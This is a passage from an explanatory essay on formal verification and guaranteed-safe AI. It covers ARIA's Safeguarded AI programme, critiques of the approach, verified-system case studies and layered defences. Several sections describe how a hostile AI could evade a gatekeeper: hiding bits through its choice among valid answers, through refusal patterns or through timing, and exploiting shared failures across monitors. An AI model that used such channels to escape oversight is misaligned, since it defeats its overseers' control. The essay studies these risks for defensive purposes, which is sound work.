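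It also needs a baseline controller that works. Turning off a heater is easy, but as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, nobody can safely disable the controller of a self-driving car in traffic, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. Some actions are irreversible, and no backup controller can take back the instructions for making a dangerous virus once an AI has sent them to someone.

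### Checking the model while the system runs

The guarantee for the tank still depends on the water warming by at most 2 degrees per step. A runtime monitor watches a running system and triggers a fallback when observations depart from the world model. If the water warms by 3 degrees in one step, the model is wrong, and the monitor can hand control to the backup before anyone works out why.

Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had proved how large the error could be. A monitor could compare the ball's actual motion with the predicted motion and switch to a backup controller when they differed too much.

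A monitor can only catch errors that affect what it measures. If the tank's sensor always reads one degree low, every rise and fall will still match the model, so the monitor will not detect the error. A monitor also has to catch an error early enough for the backup to work.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a sceptic, likes runtime monitoring but thinks it undermines the proponents' case. In his comment on Ammann's reply, he called it an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one gives people good reason to check the condition, and the model specifies what to check. Still, his remark is a fair warning that many readers will take "guaranteed" to mean that no further check is necessary.

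Developers can also limit how long they rely on a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. A shorter period makes the proof easier, because less can happen in it, but leaves less time to prove the next one. An operator who plans a power grid an hour at a time has an hour to verify the next plan, while a controller that reacts to a fault within milliseconds needs most of the proof ready in advance.

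### One correct answer, one bit of influence

A gatekeeper that checks every proposal may still let a hostile AI choose among many acceptable ones. Suppose a delivery company asks for a schedule and 1,024 schedules meet the specification. By choosing one of them, the AI can send a hidden 10-bit message, perhaps to another AI that knows the code. This is called steganography. The AI could also exploit the specification gap by picking the one schedule with a harmful side effect.

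Ammann proposes requiring the AI to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The question then determines the answer, and the AI can only choose whether to give it, which conveys at most one bit of information. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, she would accept an upper limit on the information that the AI's choice of answer can convey.

The limit applies to each question separately, so over 20 questions, an AI that chooses when to decline can produce about a million patterns of answers and refusals. A commenter also pointed out that information could leak through the time or energy the AI uses, which a proof about the answer would not cover.

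A more serious difficulty is that few useful tasks have only one right answer. There are many good ways to write a program, design a drug or plan a journey. A tie-breaking rule can sometimes help, such as requiring the valid schedule that comes first in alphabetical order. But the AI then has to prove that every earlier schedule is invalid, which can be much harder than finding a valid one. Another commenter, who had worked on program synthesis during a PhD, asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work could meet the requirements of soundness and uniqueness. Without an estimate, it's hard to say whether this is a general defence or a special tool for a few mathematical problems.

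### The scope Ammann claims and the scope she gives up

The least capable AI systems Ammann has in mind could copy themselves onto other computers, manipulate the people who talk to them or greatly help a malicious person cause large-scale harm. She excludes systems that could discover and exploit new laws of physics by thought alone, since no existing world model would cover what they might do. Within this range, she wants to contain an untrusted AI and still get useful work out of it. She does not try to change the AI's goals, and she says the approach does not solve the problem of aligning them with human values.

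Ammann thinks the approach works best where scientists understand the domain well and small disturbances do not grow chaotically. Her examples include electrical grids, supply chains and the management of research and development. She also wants verified replacements for the software and hardware that critical infrastructure depends on. She excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, because one patient's behaviour does not average out the way the behaviour of a million electricity customers may.

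This scope is narrower than that of the 2024 paper, in which Dalrymple and colleagues included a household robot, an agent that diagnoses diseases and gives medical advice, and an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate. At least the first two depend heavily on individual people.

Hatfield-Dodds complained in the same comment that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but to the urgent need for guarantees on advanced AI to argue that they are important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications can add up to wide coverage, and that secure power grids and software would leave a rogue AI or a terrorist with fewer targets. She also sees a use in diplomacy, where two countries that distrust each other could each check a proof that the other's computing cluster had stayed below an agreed limit, without seeing what it was computing.

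These are real benefits, but they only partly answer the complaint. Most people use advanced AI through chatbots and general-purpose agents, which Ammann leaves out. The gatekeeper could contain the most dangerous systems only if developers stopped offering them in any other way.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set out to build such a gatekeeper. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA wanted AI to have quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The plan had three parts: a language and platform for models and proofs, machine learning to help produce them, and real-world applications.

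Much of the early funding went to theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, mostly at universities. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages that people and AI systems would use for world models, specifications and proof certificates. ARIA also funded six teams to study how the technology should fit with law, ethics and government.

ARIA (2025) had planned to give one organisation £18 million for the machine-learning part, but it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and put the money into the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

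ARIA then changed the applications as well. It had originally planned to run physical systems under quantitative guarantees, to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. It dropped the second phase of this work, saying that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The first-phase projects would finish as planned, but new work would focus on cybersecurity. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

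The change is sensible, but it leaves the most disputed claim largely untested. Formal verification already has its best results in software, and critics mainly doubt that anyone can get useful guarantees about the physical world. The most concrete work ARIA describes on a physical application is a team's study of pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems for those uses. This is useful preparation, but the team does not yet have an AI running a supply chain under a proved bound.

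For the cybersecurity work, ARIA wants "blue teams" to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and a "red team" to attack it. The first call, which closed on 1 July 2026, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per blue team and £2 million to £3 million for the red team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA opened a second call on 4 September, before naming the winners of the first, and plans to notify the current applicants by 30 November. Each team will work in eight-week cycles and state which attackers and assumptions its proofs cover.

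The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools mature. The design she describes for them has a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together.

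## The sceptics' case from the record of verified systems

ARIA's programme has not yet proved a bound on the behaviour of a physical system. Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that anyone will soon prove such bounds for the most important dangers. Dickson gave his reasons in a 2024 essay, and Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing library Hypothesis, gave his in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

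Dickson wants more formal verification in the software that runs power plants and water treatment works, and Hatfield-Dodds says he quite likes the method. But both object to the claim that it can guarantee what AI systems do in the physical world, and much of their case rests on what it has achieved so far.

### Proofs that would have been worth a fortune

A company would have a very valuable product if it could prove that its drones never hurt anyone, or that nobody can make smallpox with its DNA synthesis machine. Such proofs would have been valuable long before anyone worried about advanced AI. Dickson reasons that if they were remotely practical, several examples should come to mind, but he knows of none for any engineered system.

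His best comparison is with self-driving cars. They rely heavily on machine learning, people can die when they fail, and companies have invested many millions of dollars in them. Engineers use formal methods to check properties of the software's simplified model of the road. But the sensors are noisy, the perception software's output is uncertain, and no company sells one of these cars with a proof that it won't crash.

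One reader of the essay offered ACAS X as a counterexample. This system advises pilots how to avoid a collision when another aircraft comes too close. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of it in 2015, and the reader said that the US aviation regulator now uses the system. The proof does concern aircraft moving through the air, but another reader pointed out that it covers only part of the problem and assumes that the planes respond correctly to control decisions and have no mechanical faults. The researchers used simulations to study many of the issues that the formal work revealed.

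ACAS X shows that Dickson's claim is slightly too broad. Engineers can prove useful things about physical motion when the task is narrow and the physics is simple. Nobody will ever produce a proof that holds without any assumptions about the aircraft, because every theorem in this field is conditional, so his argument works better as a point about how strong the assumptions have to be. For two aircraft they are strong but easy to understand, whereas the dangers that worry AI researchers involve much messier surroundings.

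Hatfield-Dodds has pressed the same point about guaranteed safe AI, which he called "vaporware" in early 2025. He asked for a demonstration and said he would love to lose his bet about the locks. A defender thought this unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old, no researcher he knew of had promised a significant project for that year, and work funded by ARIA and others would test the approach. This answer was reasonable at the time, before ARIA cut back its physical applications.

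### What the engineers proved about the Perseverance landing

Dickson's main worked example is the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. He takes it from an article by Hupcey and Campbell, *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars*. Campbell is a product manager at Siemens EDA, which makes the tools the article praises.

The rover was heading for Jezero Crater, which has boulders, ditches and tall cliffs. During the last part of the descent, a navigation system compared live camera images of the ground with stored ones and steered the lander if they didn't match. The system used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, to time the sensor data and process the images.

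Different parts of such a chip can run on different clocks. If a signal crosses from one part to another at the wrong moment, the receiving circuit may settle unpredictably on 0 or 1. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used one formal tool to find these crossings, then added logic to stop the errors from spreading. They used another to check how the chip's reset signals behaved. A third tool, the property checker PropCheck, explored every state of the design, as in model checking.

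Hupcey and Campbell write that property checking ensures a design that is "bug-free in all legal input scenarios". A property checker can establish only that the design satisfies the properties it receives, for the inputs that the engineers count as legal.

Dickson overstates the result when he describes it as a guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The article describes checks on the navigation system's design, and most of the detail concerns the chip. It makes no such claim for the rest of the lander's software. The error does not weaken his argument, since the engineers had proved even less than he thought.

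As he says, nobody had proved anything about the physical process of landing. A defective transistor could have stopped the computer, or the retrorockets could have failed to fire. If a stored image had put a cliff in the wrong place, the chip could have compared the pictures correctly and still sent the lander towards the rocks.

Dickson says that missions to Mars have failed about half the time and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. His source is Biswal and Annavarapu (2021), *A Study on Mars Probe Failures*, which covers launches from 1960 to 2020.

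The first figure matches Biswal and Annavarapu's count of 33 failed probes and 33 successful ones. They say that software flaws and programming errors together make up 9% of failures, but they name six probes, which is 17% of the 35 entries in their table. The 9% most likely applies to each category separately, since each has three entries. Nine other entries are probes that never left the craft carrying them or were lost along with it. Without those, the share is six out of 26, or 23%, so Dickson's 20% is a fair round number.

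It is still a poor measure of what verification could have prevented, because the programming category includes wrong commands that people sent unchecked. Kosmos 419, a Soviet probe launched in 1971, never left Earth orbit because of a mix-up between hours and years in its rocket stage, according to *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*. A proof that a timer counts correctly doesn't help if someone sets it to the wrong time. Investigators traced the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter to ground software that produced thruster data in English units instead of metric ones. A proof about the orbiter's own code would not have revealed this error, but one that covered the ground software and its units could have. In two more of the six, the table lists an antenna and a gyroscope, respectively, as the first thing to go wrong, and software as a later cause.

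The 50% figure is also a poor guide to the risk of a landing in 2021. Soviet probes account for 71% of the losses, many of them from the early years of spaceflight, and Biswal and Annavarapu find that the failure rate has fallen over time. So Dickson's 80% is not an estimate of the risk that Perseverance faced. Still, if half of all missions fail and 17% of the failures involve software, preventing all of those software-related failures would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 41%.

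### Has the problem only moved?

In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds makes the general version of this argument against the plan to prove an AI safe using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. He says this only moves the problem ("you've just moved it around"), because anyone who brings him such a proof must still convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. At that point, he would rather they spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

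One answer to him is to use a cautious model that allows for everything the real world might do. He doubts that this can give useful results, and in a later comment called the claim that it can "risible". A cautious model can easily become too cautious. Suppose the model of the water tank allows for any fault, including a heater that ignores its switch. Then nobody can prove any controller safe, and the best available bound on the chance of overheating is 100%, which is true but useless.

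A reader of Dickson's essay who strongly favours proof-carrying code gave an example from software. The reader could imagine proving that a program has no buffer overflows (writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it) or never drives two motors in opposite directions at once. But the program might also send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule that out, the proof would need a model of every system the program could affect. Such a claim is much harder to prove than those in most verification projects, which concern how a system itself behaves.

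Moving a problem can still be worthwhile if the new problem is easier. If an engineer no longer has to ask whether a kernel can ever crash, only whether a compiler translates C correctly, that is real progress, because many other people use and test the same compiler. Dickson expects the move to be less worthwhile for AI, partly because biology is complex, it is hard to measure the world's starting state and to match a proof to a particular machine, and help from AI may come too late.

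Several verified systems have now been in use, or under attack, for long enough to show where the problem went.

### The theorem and the price of seL4

A theorem establishes that the C code of the seL4 microkernel does only what its specification allows, whatever program runs on the kernel, including a malicious one. As Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) explain in *seL4*, it follows that the kernel never crashes, gets stuck in an infinite loop or falls to a buffer overflow attack. In 2009 they still had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and the low-level code were correct. The theorem has held since then, and the known defects are all in the unverified code.

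Klein and colleagues also discuss a cynic's objection that the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They accept this, but reply that the specification is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts. They add that the proof rules out whole classes of bug. For example, a malformed request can crash the kernel only if one of the proof's assumptions is false.

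The work also gives an unusually direct comparison between proof and ordinary use. Before the proof about the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typos or misreadings of the design, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. An earlier stage of the proof had already led to about 500 changes in the two levels of specification, roughly half of them related to bugs in the design or its algorithms.

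Klein and colleagues put the work on the kernel's design and code at 2.2 person-years and the proof at about 20, nine of which went into reusable tools and libraries. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives a total of about 25 person-years, including documentation. The proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 lines of C.

The developers expected a second kernel to take much less work, about eight person-years for code and proof together. That would be twice their estimate for a conventional kernel of the same size with no assurance. They also compared their costs with that of a high-grade security certification, which by an industry rule of thumb would have cost $87 million and provided far weaker evidence.

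Changes to a verified system require extra proof work. The developers added a simple system call in a day, then took less than a week to repair the proof. A larger set of features took several months to build and one and a half to two person-years to verify. A company that changes its product every few weeks could not have worked this way in 2009.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

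CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces do what the original program does. For a paper published in 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested it and ten other C compilers using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. If several compilers translate the same program and the results disagree, at least one compiler has made a mistake. The researchers found bugs in all eleven and reported 325 in total, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

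CompCert had bugs too. One appeared in a short function that tests whether –1 is less than or equal to an expression whose value is always 0 or 1. The test should always succeed, but it failed because the compiled program compared the values as unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative, and so treated –1 as a very large positive number. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the C code and prepares it for the rest of the compiler. Nobody had verified the front end, although the theorem relied on it.

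Two other bugs came from the formal model of the processor. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing the number –44,432, but the instruction had only 16 bits for this number, which cannot hold a signed value below –32,768. The model omitted this limit because its writers assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject a number that was too large. It did, so the omission never led to a wrong program.

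The researchers were most impressed that Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle part, which rearranges a program to make it faster. Csmith had exposed bugs in this part of every other compiler in the study. By early 2011 CompCert's developers had repaired the front end and extended the proof to cover more of it. The researchers then tested the new version for about six years of processor time, and it was the only compiler in the study for which they found no program translated wrongly.

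### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three distributed systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, and found 16 bugs. The systems came with proofs that a group of servers stays consistent even when some of them fail or messages arrive late. Such systems are hard to get right because events on different machines can happen in so many orders.

Three of the bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's, for example, did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Two were in the verification tools, which could report success when the prover had crashed or stopped early. The other 11 were in the shim, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. These included Chapar's duplicated packets and a fault in Verdi. Verdi's proof assumed that a server's saved data would survive a crash, but the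 data could disappear if the server crashed while replacing an old copy of its state with a new one.

These bugs were serious, and some could give users wrong answers. The theorem was still valid, but that would have been little help to anyone who depended on one of these systems. But Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, although unverified systems of this kind often have bugs there. The bugs were concentrated in a small amount of code, so people knew where to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing that code, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

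### The Wi-Fi proof that left out a step

In the cases so far, the bugs were mostly in code that people could identify as unverified. The proof of the Wi-Fi handshake failed to protect people for a less visible reason.

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure who the other is. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, published an attack on the handshake that worked against almost every Wi-Fi device.

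The attack goes as follows:

1. The router sends the third message, and the phone installs the key and starts to encrypt data.
2. The phone sends the fourth message to confirm this, but the attacker blocks it.
3. The router assumes that its third message got lost, so it sends it again.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time and sets its packet counter back to the start.

Resetting the counter is dangerous because it makes the phone reuse a keystream, the string of bits it makes from the key and the packet number to disguise data. The phone flips each bit of data where the keystream has a 1, so if the data is 1010 and the keystream is 0110, it sends 1100. After the reset, it uses the same keystream to send a second packet containing 0011 as 0101. An attacker who can guess the first packet can compare 1010 with 1100 to recover the keystream, then apply it to 0101 to reveal 0011.

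Everything proved in 2005 remained true, because the attacker never learns the key and both sides are who they claim to be. The model did not include when a device installs the key or what happens to the counter. Phones that followed the official standard were vulnerable, so a proof that their code matched the standard would not have protected them.

This case supports Hatfield-Dodds more strongly than any of the others. The model covered a short exchange between two computers, in a protocol that experts had studied for more than a decade, and it still left out the step that the attack exploited. A model of a city or a human body could leave out far more. But the repair was straightforward once people knew about the omission. Phones no longer reset the counter for a key they already use. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a more detailed model that included key installation and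 counters, and proved that the repaired protocol resists this kind of attack.

### Hackers against a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the most realistic trial of verified software under attack. The programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), began in 2012. Professional hackers first took control of an ordinary quadcopter without much difficulty. Researchers then rebuilt its software using verified components and programming languages that rule out common errors. The hackers were given the source code and six weeks to attack the new software, but could not get in.

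The programme repeated this with Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter made by Boeing. Engineers used seL4 to divide the software on its mission computer into compartments. Some compartments held unverified code, including a copy of Linux that handled the camera. This time DARPA gave the hackers control of the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken into it. They again failed to reach the rest of the system in the six weeks they were given.

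Dickson argues that proofs about code are very different from guarantees about what a machine does in the world. HACMS suggests that such proofs can still make a large difference to the machine's behaviour. The theorem covered only the kernel, but the kernel kept an intruder in the camera software away from the flight controls.

Nobody had proved that the helicopter would stay in the air. The evidence that the whole vehicle could withstand an attack came from a time-limited test by skilled hackers. They attacked through software, and the theorem did not cover other kinds of attack, such as shooting at the helicopter or tampering with its chips at the factory.

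### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro answered Dickson at length in the comments under his essay. He agreed with most of the specific points and accepted that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he thinks the past is a poor guide because proofs are becoming much easier to produce and attackers much stronger.

In his view, programmers rarely prove their code correct because testing has worked well enough and they can fix bugs as they appear. Chip makers, who cannot easily repair a chip after selling it, use formal methods more. This answers part of the base-rate argument well. Dickson assumes that proofs would always have been extremely valuable, but for most software they were probably not worth the effort.

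Omohundro expects AI to change both sides of that calculation. In 2024 he cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He also warned that attackers would soon have AI systems that can draw on every published vulnerability and take programs apart to look for new ones, which would make testing a weaker defence.

The seL4 figures support his point about effort. Nearly all the extra effort went into the proof, which is the part AI can most easily take over, and for the compression library lean-zip, AI wrote the code as well. If proofs become easy enough to produce, the past lack of verified software will be weak evidence about the future.

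But this explains the lack of verified software much better than the lack of proofs about physical outcomes. Car makers had no adequate model of the road and everyone on it, so more people to write proofs would not have enabled them to prove that their cars never crash. The Stanford researchers did finish their proof, and one that took less work but used the same model would have left out the same step. Stronger attackers make this problem worse, since they give people more reason to want a proof and are more likely to find whatever it leaves out.

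Omohundro cited a 2024 accident in which a container ship lost power and struck a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. He asked how much it would be worth to have designs with guaranteed protection against such accidents. A reader replied that for a voyage to be safe, engineers have to design a safe ship, managers have to approve it without removing safety features, shipwrights have to build it as designed, and the crew has to follow the manuals for years without anything too unusual happening. A proof helps with the design, but the reader suspected that most failures come later.

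Omohundro agreed that this was true today. He conceded elsewhere in the discussion that nobody can prevent physical failures in general, and that the aim should be to bound how often they occur and limit the damage. For the rest of the chain, he expects robots to do much of the physical work, with a digital copy of every machine and formal rules for its manufacture, operation and maintenance. That would take far more than proofs that are easy to produce, because somebody would still have to make sure that the digital copy matched the real ship.

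## The case for verification as one layer among several

People can still build or use a proved design wrongly, so many who work on AI safety think verification should be one safeguard among several. If a proof leaves something out, another safeguard may still prevent the harm. Engineers call this layered defence, or defence in depth. It relies less on proof than Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme does, but it works only if the safeguards do not all fail together.

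### Slices of Swiss cheese

The psychologist James Reason proposed the best-known picture of layered defence in 1990, and writers on medical safety still use it, for example in *Patient safety in dentistry*. Each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. A hazard causes harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. Reason called some holes active failures, such as a nurse giving the wrong dose. Others are latent failures, which managers or designers created earlier, perhaps by choosing two drugs with nearly identical labels (*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* explains the distinction). The picture shifts attention from the person who made the last mistake to the system that let it through.

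Writers on AI safety have adopted the idea of layered defences almost unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, includes a Swiss-cheese diagram and compares AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections substantially although none of them works every time. An update to the 2025 edition had already described developers as adopting defence in depth across training, deployment and monitoring after deployment.

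In Reason's model the holes open and close at random, which does not describe deliberate attacks well. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the model draws attention to chance as opposed to deliberate action. A nurse does not deliberately follow a pharmacist's mistake with another, but an attacker who has found a way past one safeguard will look for a way past the next.

### Six layers and the place of a proof

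AI developers put safeguards at several stages. They train a model to refuse harmful requests and to act as people intend. They evaluate it before release, partly through red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems attack it to find weaknesses. They limit who may use the model and which files, accounts and networks it may use. While it runs, they monitor what it does, and they may contain it in a sandbox, an environment that gives it few ways to affect anything outside. If something goes wrong, they respond, for instance by pausing the model and repairing the fault. Other layers are outside the developer's control, such as restrictions on the reagents needed for a biological attack.

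A proof is most useful for a layer whose job can be stated exactly. A sandbox should stop a program in one compartment from writing to another compartment's memory, much as the seL4 kernel did on DARPA's helicopter. An access check should let through only requests with valid credentials. A log should keep every entry unaltered. The gatekeepers and backup controllers that Ammann describes would also be verified layers. It is much harder to state exactly what training should achieve or what an evaluation should find.

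A proof may do even more good when it covers the software that the other layers run on. If the sandbox, the monitor and the access check all run on the same operating system, one flaw in that system could defeat all three, which is known as a common-cause failure. A verified kernel would rule out many such flaws for every layer that depends on it.

Verification can also introduce a common cause of failure across layers. Suppose the owner of the water tank adds an alarm that sounds when the sensor shows more than 50 degrees. If the sensor reads one degree low, the controller heats the water to 51 and the alarm stays silent, because both use the same reading. A fuse that melts and cuts the current when the water gets too hot would be a better second layer, though cruder, because it does not use the sensor. Similarly, a gatekeeper and a runtime monitor that rely on the same world model will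 share its errors, however carefully each is verified.

### Multiplying the misses

Suppose an AI system has three layers of defense and each misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from one shared cause, such as a flaw in the operating system. Then 1% of attacks get past all three layers because of that cause. Each layer misses another 9% for its own reasons, which adds about 0.07% (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09). The total is about 1.1%, more than ten times as much as before. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each layer still misses 10%.

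In the same example, halving one layer's separate misses, from 9% to 4.5%, lowers the total only from 1.07% to 1.04%. Removing the shared cause lowers it to about 0.07%. A proof about a component that all the layers use can therefore prevent more misses than a large improvement to any one layer.

The third layer could instead be a proof that stops every attack on 80% of routes and none on the other 20%. If attackers choose their routes at random, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%, of attacks get through. That is twice as many as with the ordinary third layer, and the proof would have to cover more than 90% of routes to do better. If attackers pick only uncovered routes, the proof makes no difference and 1% get through.

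An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

| Safeguards | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers that each miss 10% | 0.1% | 63% |
| The same layers, with a tenth of the misses shared | 1.1% | over 99.99% |
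| Two such layers and the proof, random routes | 0.2% | 86% |
| Two such layers and the proof, uncovered route | 1% | over 99.99% |
| Two such layers and the proof, covered route | 0 | 0 |

The last row holds only while the proof's assumptions do.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Well before anyone applied the question to AI, software engineers argued at length about whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the programs run side by side, and the system takes the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used a two-program version to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If the programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. Advocates of N-version programming assumed that separate teams would make different mistakes, so they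 expected large gains in reliability, and some argued that each program would need less testing.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million such inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use.

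Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make the answer wrong in borderline cases. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Many of the programmers had never met, but they found the same parts of the problem hard, and the specification had not misled them.

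Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 700 per million inputs for a single program and 40 per million for a group of three, a roughly 17-fold improvement. But if the programs had failed independently, their individual failure counts would have predicted a rate of about one per million for a group of three, roughly 40 times lower than the actual rate. Imperfect layers are likewise worth having for AI, but multiplying their miss rates assumes they fail independently and can make the whole system look far safer than it is.

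### The criticism of the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected to how Knight and Leveson had run the experiment. They thought a classroom exercise without a disciplined development process did not count as N-version programming. They called 200 acceptance tests completely inadequate for life-critical software and said a six-page specification left too little room for programs to differ. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

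Knight and Leveson replied that their students' programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Their specification was short because they had left out all advice on how to solve the problem, while the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms. They also thought the critics had counted the wrong thing, because a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, and two quite different faults can cause that. The UCLA group had not reported whether its programs failed together more often than chance would predict.

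A group that included Kelly and was led by David Eckhardt of NASA collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, this group also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Voting among three programs still reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

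The critics had a fair point about scale, since the longest of the 27 programs had about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson had also said that the result might not extend to other programs. But better testing would not necessarily have removed the shared faults. After acceptance, testers in the UCLA experiment found five more faults, two of which were identical. Five faults are far too few to prove anything, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that ordinary testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leaves the ones that many people make, which whoever writes the tests may well make too.

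Among AI safety layers, a sandbox and a model's training work in completely different ways, so they should share fewer failures than 27 programs written for the same job. Other layers are more alike. Many monitors are themselves AI models, and if a developer builds the monitor and the monitored model from similar data by similar methods, they may have the same blind spots. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting again with many versions of a program, now that language models can write them cheaply. Versions from a single language model in effect have a single author, so they are less independent than programs written by 27 students at two universities.

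Testing also cannot settle whether safeguards fail independently when failures must be extremely rare, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. For critical systems in airliners, regulators look for no more than about one failure in a billion hours. Even a billion hours of testing, which would take a single machine about 114,000 years, would give only a rough check on that figure. So if a developer multiplies the miss rates of several layers to get one in a billion, nobody can check the result by experiment. A proof can at least give an exact reason why one kind of failure will not occur under stated conditions.

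### Two imperfect defences and a persistent attacker

Tegmark and Omohundro assume that a sufficiently capable adversary will find every flaw. With the invented numbers, three fairly good layers are more likely than not to fail within a thousand independent attempts, which an AI system can make quickly. Experience with language models gives the assumption some support. Developers report that attacks which slip malicious instructions into a model's input succeed less often than before, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the success rate within ten attempts as relatively high. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and attackers keep finding new methods as developers fix the flaws they discover.

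But the figure of 63% assumes the defenders do nothing about 999 failures. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that someone notices the attacker and shuts them out for good. Each attempt then has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a chance of just under 10% of failing and ending the attack. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.1 divided by about 10.1, or about 1%. Even if the defenders notice only one failure in a hundred, the chance is about 9%. In this example the response layer helps more than another filter that stops half of all attacks, because it limits how often anyone can try.

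Attackers can get around this by practising in private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they may use open-weight models, which anyone can download, to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones. Their first visible attempt might then succeed. A 1% chance of a successful attack would also be far too high if it meant the permanent loss of human control. Layered defence is therefore weakest in the case that most worries Tegmark and Omohundro, where the adversary is very capable and defenders get no second chance.

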